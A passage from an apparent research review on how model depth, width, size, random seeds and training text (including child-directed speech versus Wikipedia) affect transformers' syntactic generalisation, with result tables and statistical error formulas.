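One of the modified models is wide and shallow, with the full embedding size of 768 but only four layers each in the encoder and decoder. Another is narrow and deep, with an embedding size of 256 and twelve layers in each half. The shallow model has more parameters, but it did no better than the deep one on questions and significantly worse on passives.

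In a second experiment, Mueller and Linzen pretrained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children, and found that extra width could even hurt generalisation. The table gives main auxiliary accuracy on the OOD questions, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. Feed-forward width increased along with embedding size.

| Layers in each half | Embedding size | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
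| 2 | 512 | 31 million | 49% |
| 4 | 512 | 46 million | 58% |
| 8 | 512 | 75 million | 73% |
| 16 | 512 | 134 million | 70% |
| 8 | 256 | 23 million | 62% |
| 8 | 384 | 50 million | 68% |
| 8 | 768 | 157 million | 61% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 268 million | 57% |

The largest model did worse than the smallest model with the same number of layers, and accuracy stopped rising with depth between 8 and 16 layers. The standard deviations between fine-tuning runs were 4 to 9 percentage points, and Mueller and Linzen pretrained each design only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Five million words is very little text for 268 million parameters, and a wide model might need more text before its size helps.

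In theory, a two-layer network can approximate any function if it is wide enough, so depth probably matters because it affects what a network learns easily. Mueller and Linzen suggest that transformers build up a sentence's structure layer by layer. Lower layers might combine "next to" with "the cats", and higher ones might attach the result to "the senator". A deeper model has room for more such steps.

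The evidence for this account is incomplete. Murty and colleagues found no correlation between a transformer's depth and how tree-like it is. Mueller and Linzen point out that these models were small and trained only on artificial data, so the question is still open for pretrained models.

### Depth at a fixed size

Adding layers normally adds parameters too. To separate the two, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, made the feed-forward part narrower whenever they added layers. If a model has L layers, an embedding size of m and a feed-forward width of f, its layers contain about

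L × (2mf + 4m²)

parameters. With m = 512, a model with 6 layers and f = 2,048 has about 18.9 million parameters in its layers, and so does one with 12 layers and f = 512. The researchers built models in this way at three total sizes, 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and pretrained each on about 131 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on English passives, on COGS and a simplified version of it, and on GeoQuery, where the task is to turn questions about US geography into database queries.

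Among models of the same total size, deeper ones generally did better on the out-of-distribution tests, but most of the gain came from the first few layers. Accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers on COGS and at 2 to 4 on its simplified version and GeoQuery. Results on passives were less regular, especially at the largest size, though the deepest models still beat the shallowest. Past a certain point, extra layers made the models worse at predicting text because the feed-forward networks became too narrow.

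Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generalised better on COGS, up to about six layers, even when they predicted text no better than a shallower model. Deeper models also predict text better, which might explain why they generalise better. To control for this, Petty and colleagues took the deeper models from earlier in pretraining, when they predicted text only as well as the shallower model did at the end. They used models of one size and a single run for each, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

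On COGS, almost all of the benefit of depth was in lexical generalisation. Even the deepest models with 374 million parameters consistently failed at structural generalisation, which is closer to what the question task requires. Very large language models have dozens of layers, far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off here. If the same holds at their scale, differences in depth are unlikely to explain much of the gap between these models.

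### What larger models learn that smaller ones miss

Size has clearer benefits when a pattern is rare in the training text. In one common formula for how well a model predicts text, the error is

L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀, A, B, α and β are constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but A/Nᵅ remains. A small model therefore never learns everything that a large one can, however much text it receives. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, investigated what the small model misses.

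They started with a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features that differ in importance, and the value of learning a feature is its importance multiplied by how often its task appears. A network of width N learns the N most valuable features. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features are worth about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05, so a network needs a width of at least 5 to learn even the rare task's most important feature.

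Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They inserted two artificial tasks into the text, one comparing tokens and one based on modular addition, and varied how often examples appeared. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. These models also got new examples right, so they had learned the pattern rather than just memorising the training examples.

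The researchers attribute the difference to forgetting. When a rare example appears, a small model adjusts its weights towards the task, but training on ordinary text undoes the change before the next example arrives. A larger model has spare weights and keeps more of what it has learned. In support of this, models learned a task less well when the same number of examples came in widely separated bursts.

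The decisive questions in the syntax tests are also rare, so this mechanism might give larger models an advantage there. But Huang and colleagues tested models of at most 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Llama 2 or PaLM, and they note that showing a model a pattern more often may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. They also widened their models while mostly keeping the same number of layers. Their findings do not contradict the results on depth, because learning a rare pattern is different from preferring one of two rules that both fit the examples.

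Size may also make built-in structure less useful. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate a sentence's parse tree along with its words, using up to 100 billion tokens. At 1 billion parameters, the best of these designs no longer had a clear advantage over an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.

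### Impossible and invented languages

Some linguists, including Chomsky, argue that language models cannot tell possible human languages from impossible ones, such as a language whose word order depends on counting. Earlier work found that GPT-2, a small model by current standards, learned impossible languages less well than English. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They altered about 10 million words of English by fixed rules, trained the models on the result, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

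The table shows how much higher perplexity was on three altered languages than on ordinary English. The first language puts the tokens in even positions before those in odd positions. The second reorders tokens in a fixed way that depends only on sentence length, and the third shuffles them at random.

| Model | Parameters | Even positions first | Fixed reordering | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
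| GPT-2 | 117 million | 30.3% | 58.3% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 17.0% | 39.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 15.0% | 36.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 13.3% | 21.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 12.1% | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 10.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages if the alteration is regular enough to preserve the meaning. The trend is much weaker within one family than across families. The fixed reordering was no easier for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller Qwen model also had smaller gaps than either Llama model, though both are larger. It was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, compared with 9 trillion for Llama 3.2, so the amount or kind of training text may matter more here than model size.

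Learning an impossible language easily also doesn't show that a model prefers rules based on sentence structure. A model that learns counting rules as readily as grammatical ones might be more likely to choose a linear rule when the examples fit both a linear and a structural one. Jia and colleagues ask whether larger models' lower sensitivity to syntax could limit their generalisation. However, when models learned grammars from a prompt, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that the advantage of ordinary grammars over position-based ones grew with model size.

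Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, gave models explicit rules and had them rearrange and relabel 45 English sentences to fit each of nine grammars. Eight of the grammars were inspired by real languages such as Welsh and Turkish, and the ninth, called "hard", combined very unusual features. The models classed as larger (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) made fewer errors than the rest, but the correlation between size and errors was only −0.31, so size accounted for about 10% of the variance.

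The companies do not publish the sizes of these models, so the division into larger and smaller is partly a guess. When the prompt also summarised the grammar and gave four examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error score of 21.1, against 34.8 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score, 14.7. All the models struggled with the hard language, although reordering words in an unusual way is in principle no harder than reordering them in a common way.

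### Where size stops helping

The gains from model size on minimal pairs level off early. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Layers | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 6 | 65% |
| 70 million | 6 | 75% |
| 160 million | 12 | 79% |
| 410 million | 24 | 82% |
| 1 billion | 16 | 82% |
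| 1.4 billion | 24 | 82% |

Increasing model size from 14 to 70 million parameters raised accuracy by ten points without adding a layer, so models can improve without getting deeper. Above 410 million parameters, accuracy did not change. The averages also hide a few patterns for which even the larger models preferred the ungrammatical sentence. These patterns involve quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few") or the link between a question word and the gap it fills.

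More training text also brings smaller and smaller gains. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), BLiMP scores rise with the size of the training corpus, but much of the learning seems to happen within the first 10 million words. Gains from adding parameters were similarly limited on the Urdu minimal pairs of *UrBLiMP* (2025). The larger Gemma 3 models were more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter one, but the difference between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models was not significant. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on several patterns, including subject-verb agreement.

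Across model families, size predicts linguistic competence less well than factual recall. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested 23 base models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The logarithm of size explained 81% of the variance in factual recall, but only about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence, a score that combines vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

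Grammar contributed very little of that growth. On BLiMP, the smallest model scored 79% and the largest 83%, and the rank correlation between size and published score was only about 0.17. Scores varied far more among models of similar size, from 71% for a Yi model to 82% for a Qwen model at 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both Yi models and both Gemma models scored poorly for their size, which suggests that something shared within a model family matters more than the number of parameters.

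*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that larger models and those with more training data tend to do better on syntax. It leaves open whether this is because they generalise better or because they have memorised more specific cases.

One way to look for memorisation is to reword a test. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, gave 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters tests reworded either by replacing words with synonyms or by restructuring sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, larger models lost more accuracy when the sentences were restructured (a correlation of 0.72 between size and loss). On SQuAD, where the model receives a passage containing the answer, larger models lost less (−0.79). Replacing words with synonyms gave the same contrast between the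 two tests.

The MMLU result is partly a consequence of how the researchers measured the drop in scores. The smallest model got only 13% of the original questions right, so its score could not fall far. Synonyms lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B by 9.7 points from 86.1 and that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by 7.0 points from 58.0, which is almost the same proportion. Restructuring sentences lowered MMLU scores by an average of only 1.6 points, compared with 7.7 for synonyms, so most models handled changes of structure that preserved the meaning well on this test.

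### Which comparisons isolate size

Models from different families usually differ in their training text, the share of code in it, the way they split words into tokens, and any training after pretraining. Any of these could cause a gap between their scores. For example, Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained a model with 11 million parameters on 100 million words, including speech to children, and it scored 71% on BLiMP. The smallest Pythia model was slightly larger and had about 3,000 times as much training text, but it scored 65%. The smaller model had a different kind of text and 16 layers instead of 6, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

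Several designs avoid at least part of the problem, though each leaves something unseparated.

| Design | Example | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sizes, same training text | Bunzeck and Zarrieß (Pythia), Huang and colleagues | Total size | Depth and width, if both change |
| Same size, different depth | Petty and colleagues | Depth | Layers and the narrower feed-forward part that pays for them |
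| One dimension changed at a time | Mueller and Linzen | The effect of each kind of growth | The dimension and the parameters it adds |

None of these studies gives ambiguous examples to large models in a prompt. Petty and colleagues did not test this because learning from a prompt becomes reliable only in models far larger than they could train. The ten models in the 2023 prompt experiments were large enough but differed in much more than size. A proper test would need a family of large models trained on identical text, with several training runs at each size, because two runs of the same design can learn different rules.

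## How much of the difference between models is chance?

Two models can score differently even when they share a design and a training text. One reason is that they may have been trained with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing it can change which rule a network learns. Another reason is the choice of test sentences, since 100 sentences are only a sample of those a researcher could have used.

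### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of inference examples. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT that chooses the label.

The runs behaved very similarly on new MNLI examples, where any two gave the same label 93% of the time on average. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on inference shortcuts, some runs did far better than others. The table covers the HANS pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

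| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The gap was even wider on some types of lexical overlap pair. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A researcher who had trained BERT once could have concluded that it does not distinguish subjects from objects, or that it usually does.

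McCoy and colleagues think that many settings of the weights fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. The runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that did badly ended up in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

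Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and found the same instability. After they adjusted for the number of test items, the spread between runs of pretrained transformers was about 7 to 18 times as large on HANS as on MNLI. The large versions of BERT and XLNet had a greater spread than the standard ones, and only RoBERTa's large version had a smaller one.

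Zhou and colleagues traced most of the instability to test items whose answers change together. If cᵢ is 1 when a model gets item i right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the variance of its accuracy on N items is

(1/N²) × [Σ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. Suppose that each of 100 items has an 80% chance of a correct answer. If the items vary independently, the covariances are zero and the standard deviation between runs is 4 percentage points. If a run gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, it is 40 points. Items in a syntax test often depend on the same rule, so a run that learns a different rule can change its answers to most of them at once.

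### Runs that follow one rule or the other

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this on the question task. They trained small transformers from scratch as language models, with 80 seeds for each setting. In one comparison, they varied the number of layers but always used a training mixture that strongly favours the hierarchical rule. The three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the OOD test, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they had learned the linear rule.

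The six-layer results are bimodal, with scores forming two separate peaks and little in between. The mean doesn't show this, because a mean of 70% could come from networks that each get about 70% of the sentences right, or from a group in which 70% of the networks get everything right and the rest get everything wrong. A repeat run would score about the same in the first case, but could score 100 points higher or lower in the second. If a share π of runs score 100% and the others 0%, the mean is π and the standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)), which is 46 points when π = 0.7.

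Zhao and colleagues suggest that the three-layer networks were too small to apply either rule systematically. If so, extra size made the networks more consistent but did not guarantee that they would learn the right rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar split among 79 transformers trained on the question task. All had perfect ID accuracy, but their OOD scores formed two clusters, one low and one high.

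Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two peaks were a side effect of marking each answer only as right or wrong. They measured the probability that each network gave to the correct answer, and the scores still formed separate groups.

### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Researchers often report that an ability appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. Zhao and colleagues argue that some of these jumps come from training only one model at each size. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The most common score rose abruptly at one size, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually for the most part.

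Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of learning the hierarchical rule is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes, and that a run scores 100% if it learns the rule and 0% if it doesn't. A researcher who trains one model per size will get a clean switch from failure to success, such as 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, about 57% of the time. The graph would appear to show a threshold even though the chance of success rises evenly from one size to the next, and the apparent threshold could easily move in a second set of runs.

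Real thresholds also exist. In the addition experiment, no network with fewer than three layers did well, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single series of models can badly overestimate the size a task requires. Increasing size can even lower the chance of success over some range. On a counting task, the share of successful runs fell and then rose as the networks got wider, while the average score of the successful runs kept improving.

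Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs by giving the last attention layer and the output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models new random weights. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into those that could answer in the required format and those that could not. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs all scored about as well as guessing or better.

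In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten learned it at 160 and at 410 million parameters. The models that learned it did so suddenly, at different points in training, when certain attention heads began to attend to the relevant tokens. Copying those heads' attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model gave it most of the ability.

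### When a smaller model wins by luck

Suppose that 80% of small runs and 90% of larger runs learn the hierarchical rule, and that a researcher trains one of each. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| | Larger model learns the rule | Larger model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model learns the rule** | 72% | 8% |
| **Smaller model does not** | 18% | 2% |

If a smaller model succeeds in 80% of runs and a larger one in 90%, the smaller model will win 8% of comparisons between single runs and the larger one will win 18%, with the rest ties. The smaller model therefore wins almost a third of the comparisons that produce a winner. A researcher would need about 200 runs of each size to detect the difference reasonably reliably.

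Chance can also produce a wide spread across a group of models. If ten models were trained with the same recipe and each independently had an 80% chance of learning the rule, there would be an 89% chance that at least one failed to learn it.

### One hundred test sentences

Sampling error would remain even if training always gave the same result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible items. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

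SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this. Take two models that score 85% and 75% on 100 items. Their standard errors are 3.6 and 4.3 points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 4.3²) = 5.6 points, and the margin is about 11. The gap of 10 points could therefore be anything from −1 to 21, and the data do not rule out that the models are equally good.

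The margin is usually narrower if both models answer the same items. Some sentences are hard for both models and others easy for both, and these say nothing about which is better. Only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

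√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n]

In all three rows of the table, the models score 85% and 75% on the same 100 sentences.

| Only the first model right (b) | Only the second model right (c) | 95% margin | Likely range of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11 | 11 points | −1 to 21 |
| 15 | 5 | 8.5 points | 1 to 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 points | 4 to 16 |

The first row is roughly what two unrelated sets of answers would give. The more the models' errors fall on the same sentences, the more certain the gap becomes. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled experiments it can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Mueller and colleagues' 2023 study used the same kind of test set for all ten models, so a paired analysis of the individual answers, unlike the overall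 scores alone, would show which gaps in the ranking are real.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, and related items can make the true margin much wider. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after he allowed for the grouping. Mueller and colleagues consider 100 sentences enough, which is reasonable for measuring how well a model handles the few structures of their artificial grammar. But if the test is meant to measure syntax more generally, the structures themselves are the sample. There are far fewer than 100 of them, and writing more sentences with new nouns would not add any.

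### What a ranking of single runs can tell

Models ranked next to each other often differ by less than the margin of error. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. This analysis covers only sampling error, not variation between training runs, because a typical ranking includes only one run of each model.

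Chance variation between training runs matters for claims about causes, such as the effect of model size or of code in the training text. With only one run per training recipe, nobody can separate the effect of the recipe from that of the random seed. This variation hardly matters to someone choosing between finished models, because if Llama 2 forms questions better than PaLM, it does so even if the difference is due to chance.

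Text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 come from the same pretraining run, so they share its chance effects, as do Flan-PaLM and PaLM. The versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama in the 2023 study differ in size, so they must come from different runs, and their gap on questions includes chance variation from both.

How much a shared pretraining run helps depends on whether more of the random variation comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied this with 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models learned from statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to compute an angle between lines that connect four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were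 either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the OOD test mixed the two groups.

The models had nearly the same error at the end of pretraining, but their best OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 seeds each, the good and bad models performed consistently, and only borderline ones changed much. Low pretraining error also did little to identify the good models. Training a bad model to imitate a good model's internal representations raised its OOD accuracy, but training it to imitate the good model's outputs did not.

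This result may not carry over to syntax, because the task was about geography and the models had only six layers. If it does carry over, repeating only the fine-tuning underestimates the role of chance. That would affect Mueller and Linzen's study of depth and width, because they repeated only the fine-tuning of their own models.

### Models that are too expensive to retrain

The largest models that researchers have pretrained repeatedly to measure chance variation are still small by current standards, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks are mostly stable. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation across the ten models was about 0.2 to 2 points on each of 13 benchmarks. It was largest on COPA, which has only 100 items,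 but the 95% sampling margin there was larger, at 8.3 points.

Other studies found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different seeds, even when the order of the training text was fixed. In a study of fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the usual sampling error.

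Models with similar average scores can also disagree on individual items. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and found similar average accuracy, apart from two outlying runs at 410 million parameters. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

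Judgements of grammar seem fairly stable too. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on minimal pairs and found that most results depended little on the seed. The patterns with more disagreement tended to have low accuracy. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP. That could reverse a small effect, but it is far too little to explain the 11-point gap between a Yi and a Qwen model of similar size. *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 models with different seeds became sensitive to grammar in much the same layers, although the neurons most involved overlapped by only about 1.5%.

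None of these studies pretrained a large model more than once and then gave each version ambiguous examples of the question task. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Larger models also succeeded more reliably on Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task, which had one right answer to learn. On the question task, however, two rules fit the examples given to the six-layer networks, and some runs still learned the wrong rule when the networks were larger.

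A large model's pretraining text contains many sentences that rule out the linear rule, so the model's seed may matter less than it did for those networks. Every model in the 2023 tense reinflection results also mixed the two rules instead of following only one.

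## Which kinds of natural-language training text help?

Models of the same size can also differ because their developers trained them on different text. Some English sentences fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, while others fit only the hierarchical one, and the proportions vary between sources such as encyclopedias and conversations with toddlers. Researchers have studied the effect of this mixture in artificial languages, where they choose every sentence, and in ordinary text, where they can compare collections or add a little new material.

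### Where the relative clause goes

In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," the relative clause comes at the end, so the main subject is next to its verb. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the clause comes between them. A model can predict "does" in the first sentence from the word just before it. In the second, the word before "does" is "sing", so the model has to connect the verb to "unicorn" across a clause that could have any length. *Sometimes I am a Tree* argues that tracking nested structure is a more efficient way to predict centre-embedded sentences than relying on neighbouring words.

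Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis tested this on the question task, where in about half of the training examples the network only has to copy a statement. They changed only the copied sentences and trained six-layer transformers from scratch on each version, with 50 random seeds per version.

Every run got all the in-distribution questions right. But when the copied sentences were all right-branching, or when there was no copying, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When the copied sentences were all centre-embedded, the runs strongly favoured it. So the copied sentences, which were not questions, helped determine which auxiliary the networks learned to move.

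The outcome was very sensitive to the mixture. Making 1% of the copied sentences right-branching sharply lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. When 99% were right-branching and 1% centre-embedded, accuracy was consistently 0%, so the networks had learned the linear rule. Removing the centre-embedded sentences raised accuracy to about 25%, which Qin and colleagues regard as random guessing. These networks followed neither rule, probably because they had never processed a statement with a relative clause in its subject.

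For tense reinflection, training examples can be centre-embedded and still fit both rules, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here." When only 5% of the examples were of this kind, most runs did worse than chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here." When 50% were, most runs got these sentences right, along with test sentences containing a relative clause. Training on relative clauses had therefore also helped the networks with prepositional phrases.

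Variety in sentence structure also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the differently shaped parse trees among the 50,000 copied sentences, all of them centre-embedded. With fewer than five shapes, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to the shapes they had been trained on and close variants. Results were unstable with 5 to 20 shapes, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the rule. But in training sets with almost all right-branching sentences, greater variety among the few centre-embedded ones led the networks to follow the linear rule more consistently.

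These results may explain structural grokking, the late switch to the hierarchical rule that Murty and colleagues observed. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the two kinds of sentence. When the training data contained only one kind, the networks learned a rule without a gradual transition.

### Speech to children and Wikipedia

Mueller and Linzen found that speech to children was better pretraining text than Wikipedia. This is unexpected if complex sentences teach the hierarchical rule, because sentences in speech to children are shorter. They pretrained eight model designs, which differed in depth and width, on 5 million words of speech to children from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations, and separately on about 10 million words of Wikipedia. The two collections had similar numbers of sentences. After fine-tuning on the ambiguous questions, the best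 design trained on speech to children chose the main auxiliary in 73% of the out-of-distribution sentences, compared with 46% for the same design trained on Wikipedia. Speech to children was better for all eight designs, by between 16 and 55 percentage points.

They then varied the amount of text. Five million words of speech to children were enough for accuracy well above 50% on questions. Reaching that level took about 100 million words of general web text or Simple Wikipedia (which uses a limited vocabulary and simpler sentences), or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. The order was the same for passives, although accuracy was high for every kind of text.

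Adding speech to children to a larger collection did not help, however.

| Pretraining text | Words | Main auxiliary accuracy on OOD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |

Accuracy fell by seven points in both cases, but neither drop was significant. Mueller and Linzen suggested that the styles may have been too different for a model to learn consistently from both at once. They proposed training on simple language first and moving to other text once the preference for structure had appeared, but did not test this. Some of these gaps may reflect chance in pretraining, because they pretrained each model only once and the 100-million-word Wikipedia model did worse than the one trained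 on 10 million words.

They give two possible reasons for the advantage of simple language. A small vocabulary repeats the same words in many contexts, which may make it easier to learn which words are nouns and which are verbs. Short sentences have a clearer structure, which could help a model get started. The two properties occur together in natural speech to children, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

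### Why the advantage may not be general

Later comparisons found no consistent benefit from child-directed language. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on equal amounts of CHILDES and Wikipedia, about 2 to 4 million words per language, and tested them on minimal pairs. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds for models that predict the next word. Zorro's minimal pairs use words common in speech to children, and CLAMS tests subject-verb agreement.

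| Test | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro (English) | 76% | 69% |
| CLAMS, English | 60% | 71% |
| CLAMS, French | 64% | 80% |
| CLAMS, German | 69% | 81% |

The advantage on Zorro came partly from pairs that involve questions. Questions make up about 40% of the English speech to children, so a model trained on it gets far more examples of them. This may also have contributed to Mueller and Linzen's result, since their main test was question formation. Their test on passives is less informative here because nearly all the models did well on it.

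Word frequency also complicates the comparison. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the CHILDES text that Padovani and colleagues used and five times in their Wikipedia text, so a test sentence about a daddy favours the model trained on CHILDES for reasons unrelated to grammar. They therefore wrote two new sets of agreement pairs, one based on word frequencies in CHILDES and the other on those in Wikipedia, and included common and rare words in both. Training on speech to children still did not give models a stronger grasp of syntax. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, likewise concluded that it is not uniquely valuable as training text. They suggest that children need less input than language models because they learn from it more efficiently.

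In their 2026 assessment of the poverty of the stimulus, Yang and colleagues used a broader imitation of a child's input, containing up to 50 million words. About three quarters of it was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations between adults, and the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. They compared it with equal amounts of Wikipedia text. For questions, they tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" than to a version that begins with the wrong auxiliary.

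| Words of training text | Child-scale text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 million | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| 50 million | 54.1% | 58.7% |
| 100 million | 51.9% | 60.4% |

Yang and colleagues write that child-scale text was more effective for questions, based on a statistical model fitted to all their results. But their transformers and LSTMs were both more accurate when trained on Wikipedia, at every size. All these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so neither kind of text taught the models much about these questions. GPT-2, which has the same design as their larger transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%.

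The ranking of the training texts also depended on the phenomenon tested. After 100 million words, the transformers trained on child-scale text were right on 73% of the pairs that test which noun a word like "herself" refers to, compared with 61% for those trained on Wikipedia. Removing the decisive questions from the training text had no consistent effect. At 10 million words, the models scored 55.7% on questions when trained without them and 55.0% when trained with them.

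Some of the benefit of training on speech to children may come from features it shares with speech between adults. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) altered training text to remove information about either syntax or which words occur together, then tested how well models learned verb meanings. Disrupting syntax harmed learning in every case, but less so for speech, whether to children or between adults, than for writing. Because they tested verb meaning rather than syntactic rules, their study only suggests a possible explanation for Mueller and Linzen's result.

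### Adding the missing sentences

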